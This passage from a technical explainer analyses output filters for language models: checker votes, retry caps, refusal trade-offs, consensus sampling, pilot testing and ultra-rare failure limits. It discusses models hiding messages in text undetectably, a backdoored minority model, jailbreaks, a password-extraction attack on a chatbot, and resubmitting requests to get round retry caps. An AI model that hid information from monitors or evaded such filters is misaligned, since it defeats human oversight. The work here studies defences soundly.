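| 100% | almost all | 1 in 100,000 | almost all | 1 in 10,000 |

Doubling R doubles the bound on bad releases and squares the chance of refusal. If the checks are independent, a developer can therefore offset the risk from many more retries by adding a few checks. Refusing only 1% of requests for which one proposal in a thousand is good requires an R of about 4,600. Keeping bad releases below 1 in 100,000 then requires a p_b of about 2 in a billion, which a 20-of-26 rule achieves with the same checkers. But each hopeless request would use about 64,000 units before the filter refuses it. Stopping the checks early on each output reduces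 that number without changing the chance of refusal or of a bad release.

With a weak checker, the bound becomes useless after a few draws. Iyengar derives a similar bound, which implies that a small number of draws works almost as well as it would if the checker never approved a wrong answer. But in Iyengar's MATH-500 data, a single judge call approved about half of the wrong answers, so the bound reaches 100% at the second draw.

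Some systems release the last candidate when the attempts run out. Zhao and colleagues calculate the cost of this policy, which equals the cost of refusing, but the outputs are much worse. In the first example, 89% of the outputs that the two-out-of-three rule rejected were bad, so the last candidate would usually be bad.

### Failures per release and per request

Once the filter can refuse, there are two failure rates:

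```
failures per request = failures per release × (1 − refusal rate)
```

For the mix of 99% ordinary and 1% hopeless requests, with p_b at one in a million and a cap of R = 10, the rates of bad outputs per release and per request are both about 1 in 3 million. Without the cap, both would be 1%. But if an attacker sends only hopeless requests, every release is bad, even though only 1 request in 100,000 leads to a release. Someone deciding whether to trust a released output needs the rate per release, while an operator estimating total harm needs the rate per request.

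The difference can be large in practice. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) tests a panel of four models that answers a question only if the models agree. This is a vote among answers, not an approval vote, but the arithmetic is the same. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, the panel gave these results:

| Agreement needed | Questions answered | Wrong, per answer | Wrong, per question |
|---|---|---|---|
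| None | 100% | 26.6% | 26.6% |
| Three of four | 71.8% | 11.2% | 8.0% |
| All four | 53.4% | 7.5% | 4.0% |

Requiring unanimous approval cuts the number of wrong answers per question asked by a factor of 6.6, partly because the system answers fewer questions. The share of released answers that are wrong falls by a factor of 3.5.

Rare failures also add up over many requests. If each request has a 1 in 100,000 chance of ending in a bad release, 100,000 independent requests have a 63% chance of producing at least one. Users can also get around the retry cap by resubmitting the same request. Someone who submits a hopeless request 1,000 times gets up to 10,000 attempts and about a 1% chance of a bad release, so the developer needs to limit repeated submissions as well.

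### Why later attempts are less reliable

More retries of one fixed request reduce refusals but do not change the share of releases that are bad. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* proves this for each step of a long task. It also shows that to guarantee a 95% chance of completing 100 steps correctly, fewer than about 1 in 1,950 accepted results can be wrong at each step. If more are wrong, no retry limit can give that guarantee.

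Across a mix of requests, retries make the average release worse. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) reports this on HumanEval, with the standard tests as the checker and stricter tests to decide which programs were correct. Programs that passed after more attempts were more likely to be wrong. Most problems were either easy or hard for a given model. Programs for the easy ones passed within a few attempts, so later attempts were mostly at hard problems, where a larger share of the programs that pass are wrong. The odds formula implies this, and *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives the same relationship for a checker that approves every correct solution.

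Stroebl and colleagues also give a simple model, with values based on Llama 3.1 8B. The generator is right 87% of the time on easy problems, which make up 58% of the total, and 13% of the time on hard ones. The tests approve every correct program and a quarter of wrong ones. These values give:

| Attempt | Problems with a release at this attempt | Bad share of these releases | Bad share of all releases so far | Refusals if the filter stops here |
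|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.9% | 16.5% | 16.5% | 33.1% |
| 2 | 14.6% | 42.0% | 21.0% | 18.4% |
| 3 | 6.7% | 58.2% | 23.9% | 11.7% |
| Unlimited | | | 28.4% | 0% |

A rejection is evidence that the problem is hard. Hard problems make up 42% of all problems, but 83% of those still without a release after the first attempt. A developer could therefore require more approvals on later attempts.

The table also shows when to stop retrying. If a bad release does V times as much harm as a good one does good, another attempt is worth making only if the bad share of its releases is below 1/(1 + V). When harm and benefit are equal, that threshold is 50%, so the filter should make two attempts. It should make one if the harm is twice the benefit, and none if the harm is ten times the benefit. This calculation ignores the cost of computing. In Stroebl and colleagues' experiments with V = 4, the best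 cap was five attempts or fewer for all four models they compared in detail.

The caps are this low because the checker is weak. With p_b at one in a million, later attempts are still riskier than early ones, but the risk starts so low that many more attempts are worth making. The experiments used human-written tests, which a live system rarely has. The bad share rose much faster for some models than for others, and Stroebl and colleagues could not explain why.

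They also found that programs from weaker models were more likely to be wrong even after passing the tests. Iyengar found that the tests let through a larger share of a strong model's wrong programs. Both findings can hold because weak models write so many more wrong programs. If a strong model's first attempt is right more often than a weak model's accepted programs are, no number of retries will make the weak model as accurate.

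### Consensus sampling

Approval votes fail if the checkers cannot recognise a bad output. For example, a model might hide a message in ordinary-looking text, and some ways of doing this are provably undetectable from the text alone. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) proposes a rule that compares how likely several models are to produce the same output, without inspecting the output itself.

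The rule uses m models and assumes that at least h of them are safe, without knowing which. For each request:

1. The system picks one of the m models at random, and that model generates an output.
2. The system calculates the probability that each of the m models would generate exactly this output.
3. It releases the output with probability (average of the h smallest values) / (average of all m values).
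4. Otherwise it tries again, and it refuses after R attempts.

With three models and h = 2, the system always releases an output if all three models give it the same probability. If one model gives it a probability of 3% and the other two give it 0.01%, the system releases it only about 1% of the time.

The safety bound follows from step 3. The chance that the system proposes a given output is the average of all m probabilities. Multiplying by the release probability leaves the average of the h smallest, which cannot exceed the average over any h of the models, including the safest h. Adding this up over all unsafe outputs and over R attempts gives

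```
chance of an unsafe release ≤ R × (average risk of the h safest models)
```

where a model's risk is its chance of producing an unsafe output. If the two safe models each have a risk of one in a million and R is 10, the bound is again 1 in 100,000, whatever the third model does. Kalai and colleagues show that the unsafe models can do no more than choose among R outputs drawn from the safe ones, or cause a refusal. With R = 10, this choice can leak at most about 3.5 bits of hidden information per request.

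The chance of refusal depends on how much the models overlap. For two models, the overlap is the sum, over all possible outputs, of the smaller of their two probabilities. It is 1 if the models are identical and 0 if they never produce the same output. If two of three models are safe and their overlap is 0.2, each attempt succeeds at least 10% of the time, so the system refuses at most 35% of requests with R = 10 and 0.5% with R = 50. Unlike the safety bound, this limit on refusals requires a majority of the models to be safe.

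| | Approval votes | Consensus sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Main assumption | Checkers approve bad outputs less often than good ones | At least h models rarely produce unsafe outputs |
| Information needed | The output itself | The probability each model gives the output |
| Bound on bad releases per request | R × p_b | R × average risk of the h safest models |
| Main cause of refusals | Few good proposals that pass | Little overlap between models |

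Adding independent checks can push p_b far below the generator's own error rate. Consensus sampling offers no such improvement, because its bound is never lower than the average risk of the safest models, except when it always refuses. It protects against a minority of bad models, such as one with a hidden backdoor, but not against a mistake or a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around safety training) that affects all the models.

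The main practical obstacle is too little overlap between models' outputs. Overlap can be high for yes-or-no answers, but two safe models may almost never write the same long text. *Defense via Consensus* (2026) applies a related rule to short pieces of text, and its method still refuses at points where two reference models share no possible continuation.

Kalai and colleagues tested their method, consensus sampling, on 30 image prompts, with two ordinary sources and one that hid a card number in its images. Choosing a source at random would release a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling never released one, and its refusal rate fell from 37% with one attempt to zero with four. With only 30 prompts, the true rate of releasing hidden numbers could still be as high as 12%. The test was also easy, because the bad source gave its own images a probability of one, which made them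 stand out.

### A version that never refuses

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes "reliable" consensus sampling, which always returns an output. If all R attempts fail, the system returns to the rejected candidates with the highest release probabilities. For each candidate, it adds up the m − h largest probabilities the models gave it, then releases the one with the highest total.

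This adds a term to the safety bound, equal to the chance that all R attempts fail times the chance that the fallback output is unsafe. The paper treats the term as negligible because it shrinks exponentially as R grows. But the chance that all R attempts fail is simply the refusal rate of the original method, which averaged 72% in the paper's own tests with a minority of unsafe models:

| Outcome per request | Original | Version without refusals |
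|---|---|---|
| Output from a safe model | 20.4% | 82.9% |
| Output from an unsafe model | 7.8% | 17.1% |
| Refusal | 71.8% | 0% |

The share of releases that came from unsafe models fell from 28% to 17%, but the share of requests that ended with an output from an unsafe model more than doubled. When the unsafe models colluded, that share rose from 16% to 32%.

These figures show which model wrote each output, not whether the output was harmful. This probably makes the original method look worse than it is, because it tends to release an unsafe model's output only if safe models could plausibly have written it too. The new version's fallback doesn't guarantee this. If the safe models have no outputs in common, the original method can refuse every time, but the new version always releases a candidate it has already rejected.

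## Choosing n and k from data and testing the choice

A developer rarely knows the approval rates in advance and has to estimate them from a pilot, a small trial on labelled outputs. Watts and Sokol ran two pilots and then tested the resulting forecasts. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Generate a sample of outputs for the kind of request the filter will handle, and label each one good or bad.
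2. Run many checks on every output, and record the verdicts and the cost.
3. Estimate the rates and use them to find the cheapest pair of n and k that meets the target.
4. Run the filter on fresh outputs and label what it releases.

The last step needs fresh outputs because step 3 compares hundreds of pairs on one sample, and the winning pair is likely to perform better on that sample than it would on new outputs.

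Watts and Sokol made two forecasts from each pilot. The shared-rate forecast (their first estimator) uses one approval rate for all bad outputs, and the output-specific forecast (their second) uses a separate rate for each sampled output.

### A maths question under pressure

The maths task uses a single question, which asks for the positive value of p that makes the roots of x² + px + 12 = 0 differ by 1. The answer is 7. GPT-4o-mini almost always answered correctly at first. A scripted user then replied that the answer was probably 5 and asked the model to reconsider. The model's second answer was wrong in 62 of 100 trials.

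The checkers were also GPT-4o-mini. Each saw the question and the final answer, but not the conversation, and independently judged whether the answer was correct. Watts and Sokol ran 50 checks on each of the 100 answers. The checkers approved wrong answers in 640 of 3,100 checks and correct answers in 1,386 of 1,900, which gives the approval rates of 0.206 and 0.729 used in earlier sections.

In the test, a filter with six checks ran until it had released 1,000 answers, which took 2,405 proposals. Of the released answers, 156 were wrong, a failure rate of 15.6% with a 95% confidence interval of 13.4% to 17.8%. The shared-rate forecast was 15.5% and the output-specific forecast was 17.2%. The cost per release was 6.61 generations, against forecasts of 6.42 and 6.48.

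Both forecasts fall inside the interval, so this test cannot show which is better. This is unsurprising because the checkers in this task see little more than a number, and wrong answers can differ in only a few ways.

### A chatbot with a password

In the other task, GPT-3.5-turbo plays a customer service bot for a company called LaborCorp. Its instructions contain an employee access key, "CheeseGator", and forbid it to reveal any part of the key. Watts and Sokol found an attack prompt that made the bot leak something about the key in 11 of 50 replies.

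The checkers, a slightly later version of GPT-3.5-turbo, read the attack and the reply and wrote out their reasoning about whether the reply was acceptable. Another call to the model then turned that reasoning into a yes or no, because GPT-3.5-turbo did not reliably output its verdict in a fixed format. This extra call is partly why a check costs 1.41 times as much as a reply. In the pilot, the checkers approved leaking replies in 101 of 550 checks and safe ones in 1,858 of 1,950.

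The filter released 1,000 replies from 1,137 proposals. Of the released replies, 32 leaked information, a failure rate of 3.2% with an interval of 2.3% to 4.5%. The shared-rate forecast of 2.2% is just below the interval, and the output-specific forecast of 4.2% is inside it.

The filter rejected 137 replies, of which 136 leaked and only one was safe. Another 32 leaking replies passed, so the generator produced 136 + 32 = 168 leaking replies.

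| | Shared-rate forecast | Output-specific forecast | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals that leak | 22% | 22% | 14.8% |
| Leaking replies that pass | 8% | about 16% | 19% |
| Failure rate | 2.2% | 4.2% | 3.2% |

Two errors partly cancelled in the shared-rate forecast, making it look more accurate than it was. The generator leaked less often than in the pilot, and the checkers missed more than twice as many leaks as forecast. With the correct leak rate of 14.8%, the shared-rate forecast would have been 1.4%, less than half the true figure. The output-specific forecast would have been 2.6%, which is within the interval.

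The difference in leak rates may be chance, since 11 leaks in 50 replies are compatible with a true rate from about 13% to 35%. The difference in misses is too large to be chance if the true pass probability was 8%, but it fits the earlier evidence that some leaking replies are much more convincing than others.

Both tests repeated one request many times, so they show only that a pilot on a request can forecast the filter's performance on fresh outputs for the same request. A developer with real customers needs to forecast performance on requests that weren't in the pilot, and neither test shows that a pilot can do this. Watts and Sokol call the study a proof of concept and advise anyone with a high-stakes application to run their own experiments.

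### Three approvals or four

The 2026 version of the paper gives the tested rule as four approvals out of six. The published forecasts do not match that rule. Putting the pilot rates into the formulas gives:

| | Three of six | Four of six | Published forecast | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths task, failure rate | 15.5% | 3.7% | 15.5% | 15.6% |
| Maths task, cost per release | 6.5 | 8.8 | 6.42 | 6.61 |
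| Password task, failure rate | 2.2% | 0.35% | 2.2% | 3.2% |

In the maths test, the filter released 41.6% of proposals, which also fits a threshold of three approvals. The expected share is 43% for three of six and 31% for four of six. The number four most likely comes from the 2024 version, where it counts disapprovals and so is equivalent to three approvals.

The password counts are less clear. With shared approval rates, a three-of-six rule should wrongly reject about one safe reply in 14,000, and a four-of-six rule about one in 530. The filter wrongly rejected one in 969. But a single oddly worded safe reply could explain that rejection, while a four-of-six rule would have to let through 15 times as many leaks as the shared-rate formula predicts.

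The mistake matters to anyone who checks the method against the paper, because if the paper is read literally, the maths test's failure rate was four times what the formula predicts. With three approvals, the formula's prediction is almost exactly right.

### More outputs or more checks per output

A developer with a fixed budget for the pilot can label many outputs and check each a few times, or label a few and check each many times. Watts and Sokol chose the second option, and their error margins hide what it costs. They give the approval rate for leaking replies as 0.184 with a standard error of 0.017, which treats all 550 verdicts as independent. But the verdicts come from only 11 replies. If two verdicts on the same leaking reply have a correlation of 0.3, the 550 verdicts are worth

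```
550 / (1 + 49 × 0.3) = 35 independent verdicts
```

and the standard error is about 0.065. Further checks on the same 11 replies would barely reduce it.

Han works out what repeated verdicts can identify. Suppose each bad output gets R checks and X of them approve. For any number of unanimous checks j up to R, an unbiased estimate of the chance that a bad output passes all j is

```
average over bad outputs of  C(X, j) / C(R, j)
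```

This is the share of all sets of j verdicts, out of the R collected, that contain only approvals. For an output with 5 approvals out of 10, the estimated probability that three checks all approve is 10/120, or 8.3%. The output-specific estimator would give 0.5³, or 12.5%, and its estimates are too high on average because it treats approval rates raised by luck as the true rates. The same counting works for any k as long as n is no larger than R, so a developer with 50 verdicts per output can use it for every rule with up to 50 checks. It needs no assumption about how approval rates vary.

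Two checks per output are enough to estimate the correlation between verdicts. If m₁ is the chance that one check approves a bad output and m₂ the chance that two both do,

```
correlation = (m₂ − m₁²) / (m₁ × (1 − m₁))
```

In simulations with 4,000 bad outputs and a true correlation of 0.30, Han's estimate was 0.274 with two checks per output and almost exact with three or more. Han suggests using the estimate as a quick test of whether to spend money on more checks, if the correlation is low, or on a different kind of checker, if it is high.

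Distinguishing errors that always pass from errors that nearly always pass takes many more checks per output. Han simulated two cases. A tenth of the bad outputs had an approval rate of exactly 1 in the first case and 0.97 in the second. With five checks per output, the results were nearly identical. With 50, the fitted distribution put a tenth of the bad outputs at exactly 1 in the first case and none there in the second. As a rough rule, R checks cannot distinguish an approval rate of 1 from a rate within about 1/R of 1.

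A developer can also test the distribution by fitting it to a few checks per output, then comparing its forecast for more checks with new verdicts. Han fitted a Beta distribution to eight simulated verdicts per output. It forecast a failure rate of 4.6% when all five of five checkers must approve, and the true rate was 4.7%. However, the simulated approval rates also followed a Beta distribution, so the test could not show how accurate the forecast would be if the assumed shape were wrong.

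The pilot should use bad outputs that the generator itself produced, because a checker may catch errors invented for the test and still miss the kind this generator tends to make.

### Choosing a rule takes less accuracy than forecasting its failure rate

Iyengar built a planner called SPLIT that uses a labelled pilot to divide a computing budget between generating answers and checking them. Depending on the task, it chooses which models to use, how many answers to draw, how many judges should vote or how strict a verifier should be. Iyengar fitted it on half of the problems in each benchmark and scored its choices on the other half. The loss is the gap, in percentage points of problems solved, between SPLIT's plan and the best plan in hindsight.

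| Task | Planner's loss | Fixed rule | Fixed rule's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, competition problems (simulated verifier) | 0.54 | Always use the strongest model | 12.35 |
| CodeContests, programs checked by tests | 0.62 | Use the most accurate model for its price | 3.74 |
| GPQA, with language-model judges | 0.02 | Split the budget by a published formula | 1.20 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, repairs to real software | 0.33 | Always require a verifier score of 0.5 | 2.62 |

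Each fixed rule did well in at least one setting. Always using the strongest model scored only 0.94 points below the planner on CodeContests, a difference that could be due to chance. It did badly on MATH because it submitted nothing when the budget was too small for even one answer from that model.

In the software repairs, the best threshold depended on how many attempts were allowed. With only one attempt, requiring a score of 0.5 cut the share of solved issues from 32.5% to 25.1%, because correct repairs that the verifier rejected could not be retried. The planner used no verifier for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two and a stricter one for four or more. When Iyengar gave the planner average verifier error rates instead of rates that vary with the issue, its loss rose from 0.33 to 2.36 points, nearly as large as the fixed threshold's loss.

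The planner often chose well even when its forecasts were poor. On MATH, its largest forecasting error at a given budget averaged 11 points, yet its choices lost only about half a point. Most of the error arose because one half of the problems was harder than the other. This shifted the forecasts for all plans by similar amounts, so their order barely changed.

A developer who wants the most correct answers for a given budget can manage with a modest pilot, because an error shared by all plans cancels out when they are compared. Guaranteeing that at most one release in 1,000 is bad is harder, because that error still affects the estimate for any single plan.

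### Measuring again when the generator changes

A pilot describes one generator and one set of checkers, and a stronger generator's mistakes are usually harder to catch. Suppose a developer replaces a generator that is wrong 80% of the time with one that is wrong 10% of the time, and the share of wrong programs that pass a fixed set of tests rises from 1.5% to 31%, the two ends of the range that Iyengar measured across 17 generators. If correct programs always pass, the odds of a bad release change as follows:

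```
old generator:                       0.8/0.2 × 0.015 = 0.060     failure rate 5.7%
new generator, old pass rate:        0.1/0.9 × 0.015 = 0.0017    failure rate 0.17%
new generator, measured pass rate:   0.1/0.9 × 0.31  = 0.034     failure rate 3.3%
```

The upgrade helps, but a developer who kept the old pass rate would expect a failure rate 20 times lower than the real one.

Checkers that give a score are easier to adjust. Iyengar compared wrong answers from a large and a small Llama model on MATH-500 using 19 reward models. At a fixed cutoff, 16 of the 19 passed the large model's wrong answers more often. After Iyengar reset each cutoff so that 90% of each generator's correct answers passed, the pattern disappeared, and only 9 of the 19 still passed more of the large model's errors. A fixed set of tests has no cutoff to reset. A panel of voting checkers can be adjusted by changing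 k, but choosing the new k requires a new pilot.

The same applies when the requests change. In another of Iyengar's experiments, forecasts based on a few of the oldest coding systems badly underestimated how many issues a larger pool of mostly newer systems would solve.

### What a small pilot cannot rule out

Watts and Sokol give two estimates of the cost of reaching one failure in a trillion: 109 and 160 times the cost of an unchecked output. The first is based on 100 sampled outputs and the second on 50. Both hold only if the generator never produces a bad output more convincing than the bad ones in the sample.

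The sample cannot establish that. If a kind of output makes up a share x of proposals, the chance that N samples include none of it is (1 − x)^N. Setting this to 5% gives the largest share that is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with seeing none:

```
x = 1 − 0.05^(1/N)  ≈  3/N
```

Medical researchers use the same calculation for side effects that do not appear in a trial. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives the exact form for small pilots, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes the approximation, known as the rule of three.

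With 100 samples the limit is about 3%, and with 50 it is about 6%. If that share of proposals consisted of bad outputs with higher approval rates than any good one, the earlier floor, β/(β + 1 − b), would be

```
maths task:      0.03 / (0.03 + 0.38)    = 7%
password task:   0.058 / (0.058 + 0.78)  = 7%
```

So the pilots cannot rule out a failure rate that stays at 7% however many checks the filter runs. That is 70 billion times the estimated one in a trillion. There is no particular reason to think the true floor is that high, but the pilots provide no evidence that it is below a few percent.

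The 1,000-release test on the password task narrows this a little. It found 32 convincing leaks, about three times the number of leaks of any kind in the whole pilot. Fifty more checks on each of these replies would have shown whether any had a higher approval rate than ordinary safe replies. Labelling the outputs a filter releases is an efficient way to find convincing bad ones, because the filter has already removed the obvious ones.

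Testing released outputs directly requires no assumptions about approval rates, but the rule of three still determines how many outputs must be labelled. The table assumes that every released output tested turns out to be good and that labelling each one takes a minute.

| Failure rate to confirm | Releases to label | Labelling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 5 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 50 hours |
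| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 500 hours |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 50,000 hours |
| 1 in a trillion | 3 trillion | 5.7 million years |

To pass the test reliably, a filter needs a failure rate well below the target. A filter with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 completes 3,000 releases without a failure only 5% of the time, while one that is ten times as reliable does so 74% of the time. The labels must also be more accurate than the filter. A reviewer who misses one bad output in ten has little effect on the measured failure rate, but if the true rate is 1 in 10,000, a reviewer who wrongly marks one good output in 1,000 as bad will record about ten false failures for every real one.

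### The same problem in aircraft software

Engineers reached this limit decades ago with software for aircraft and nuclear plants. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system that may fail at most once in a billion ten-hour flights. Its mean time to failure is about 10 billion hours, so running one copy until it fails would take over a million years on average. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

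Systems that receive few requests and process test inputs quickly need less testing time. By Butler and Finelli's formula, a system that receives one input a day and can process a test input in a tenth of a second needs only 1.3 years of testing for the same target. Many tests of a language-model filter can also run in parallel. But Butler and Finelli point out that someone must determine whether each answer is correct, and for a filter this is usually the slow part. A program that could label outputs automatically would speed up the test, but if it worked without an answer key, it would be more useful as a checker.

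They also explain why engineers cannot avoid the problem by combining several less reliable programs. Suppose each program fails once in 100,000 hours. If failures are independent, a given pair fails together about once in 10 billion hours. If the pair actually fails together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing will probably show no joint failure, and the engineers may conclude that the programs fail independently. For a system of three such programs, that conclusion would overstate reliability about 300-fold. Experiments have disproved independence for programs with high failure rates, but no feasible experiment can confirm it at the low failure rates these systems need.

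A test can be too small to show that checkers tend to miss the same bad outputs. If two checkers each miss one bad output in 1,000 and their misses are independent, both will miss about one in a million. Suppose they actually both miss one in 100,000. A test on 10,000 bad outputs would show no joint miss about 90% of the time, so the results would usually look consistent with independence.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what a perfect test record is worth. For someone who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the chance of another t hours without failure after t₀ hours without one is

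```
t₀ / (t₀ + t)
```

If 1,000 releases in a row have been good, this calculation gives an even chance that the next 1,000 will all be good and a 9% chance that the next 10,000 will be. Much greater confidence requires strong beliefs held before the test, and those beliefs need their own evidence. A good record with similar systems provides only limited evidence. If a developer's last ten filters all met their targets, and nothing else is known, the same kind of calculation gives the next filter an 11/12 chance of meeting its target.

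Fixing faults as they appear also has diminishing returns. In test data from one command and control system, between the 40th and the 130th failure, testing time grew about twelvefold but the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testers find the frequent faults first, so later fixes remove rarer faults and reduce the failure rate less. A developer who rewrites the checkers' prompt after every bad release should expect something similar. Each rewrite can also introduce new misses, so earlier evidence no longer fully applies.

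### Forecasting failures rarer than the sample

Statistical methods can extend a test somewhat beyond its sample size. A developer can estimate the probability that each request leads to a bad output, rather than only recording whether it did. A sample in which no request fails may still contain some requests with a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 and a few with 1 in 100. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics engineers use to predict rare floods, uses the pattern among the highest probabilities to estimate how much higher they will go in a larger set of requests.

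*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) tests this on 7,725 harmful requests, made by rewording 309 originals 25 times each. Estimates from 30% of the requests reliably predicted how likely the other 70% were to include one whose risk exceeded a given level. This extrapolates only a little, since the 70% is just over twice as large as the 30%. The random split also seems to have put versions of the same original in both groups, which would make the prediction easier.

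*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) goes further, with forecasts for deployments up to 1,000 times as large as the sample. The paper argues that the method should extend to billions of requests, because this requires only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot, but it did not test forecasts at that scale. The method also assumes that future requests resemble those in the sample, which is not true when an attacker searches for weaknesses.

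These methods forecast the risk from a model's outputs, but a developer could also apply them to a filter's pass probabilities. If they could extrapolate by a factor of a thousand there too, a pilot with 1,000 requests could support forecasts of about one failure in a million. Forecasting one failure in a trillion would require extrapolating a million times further.
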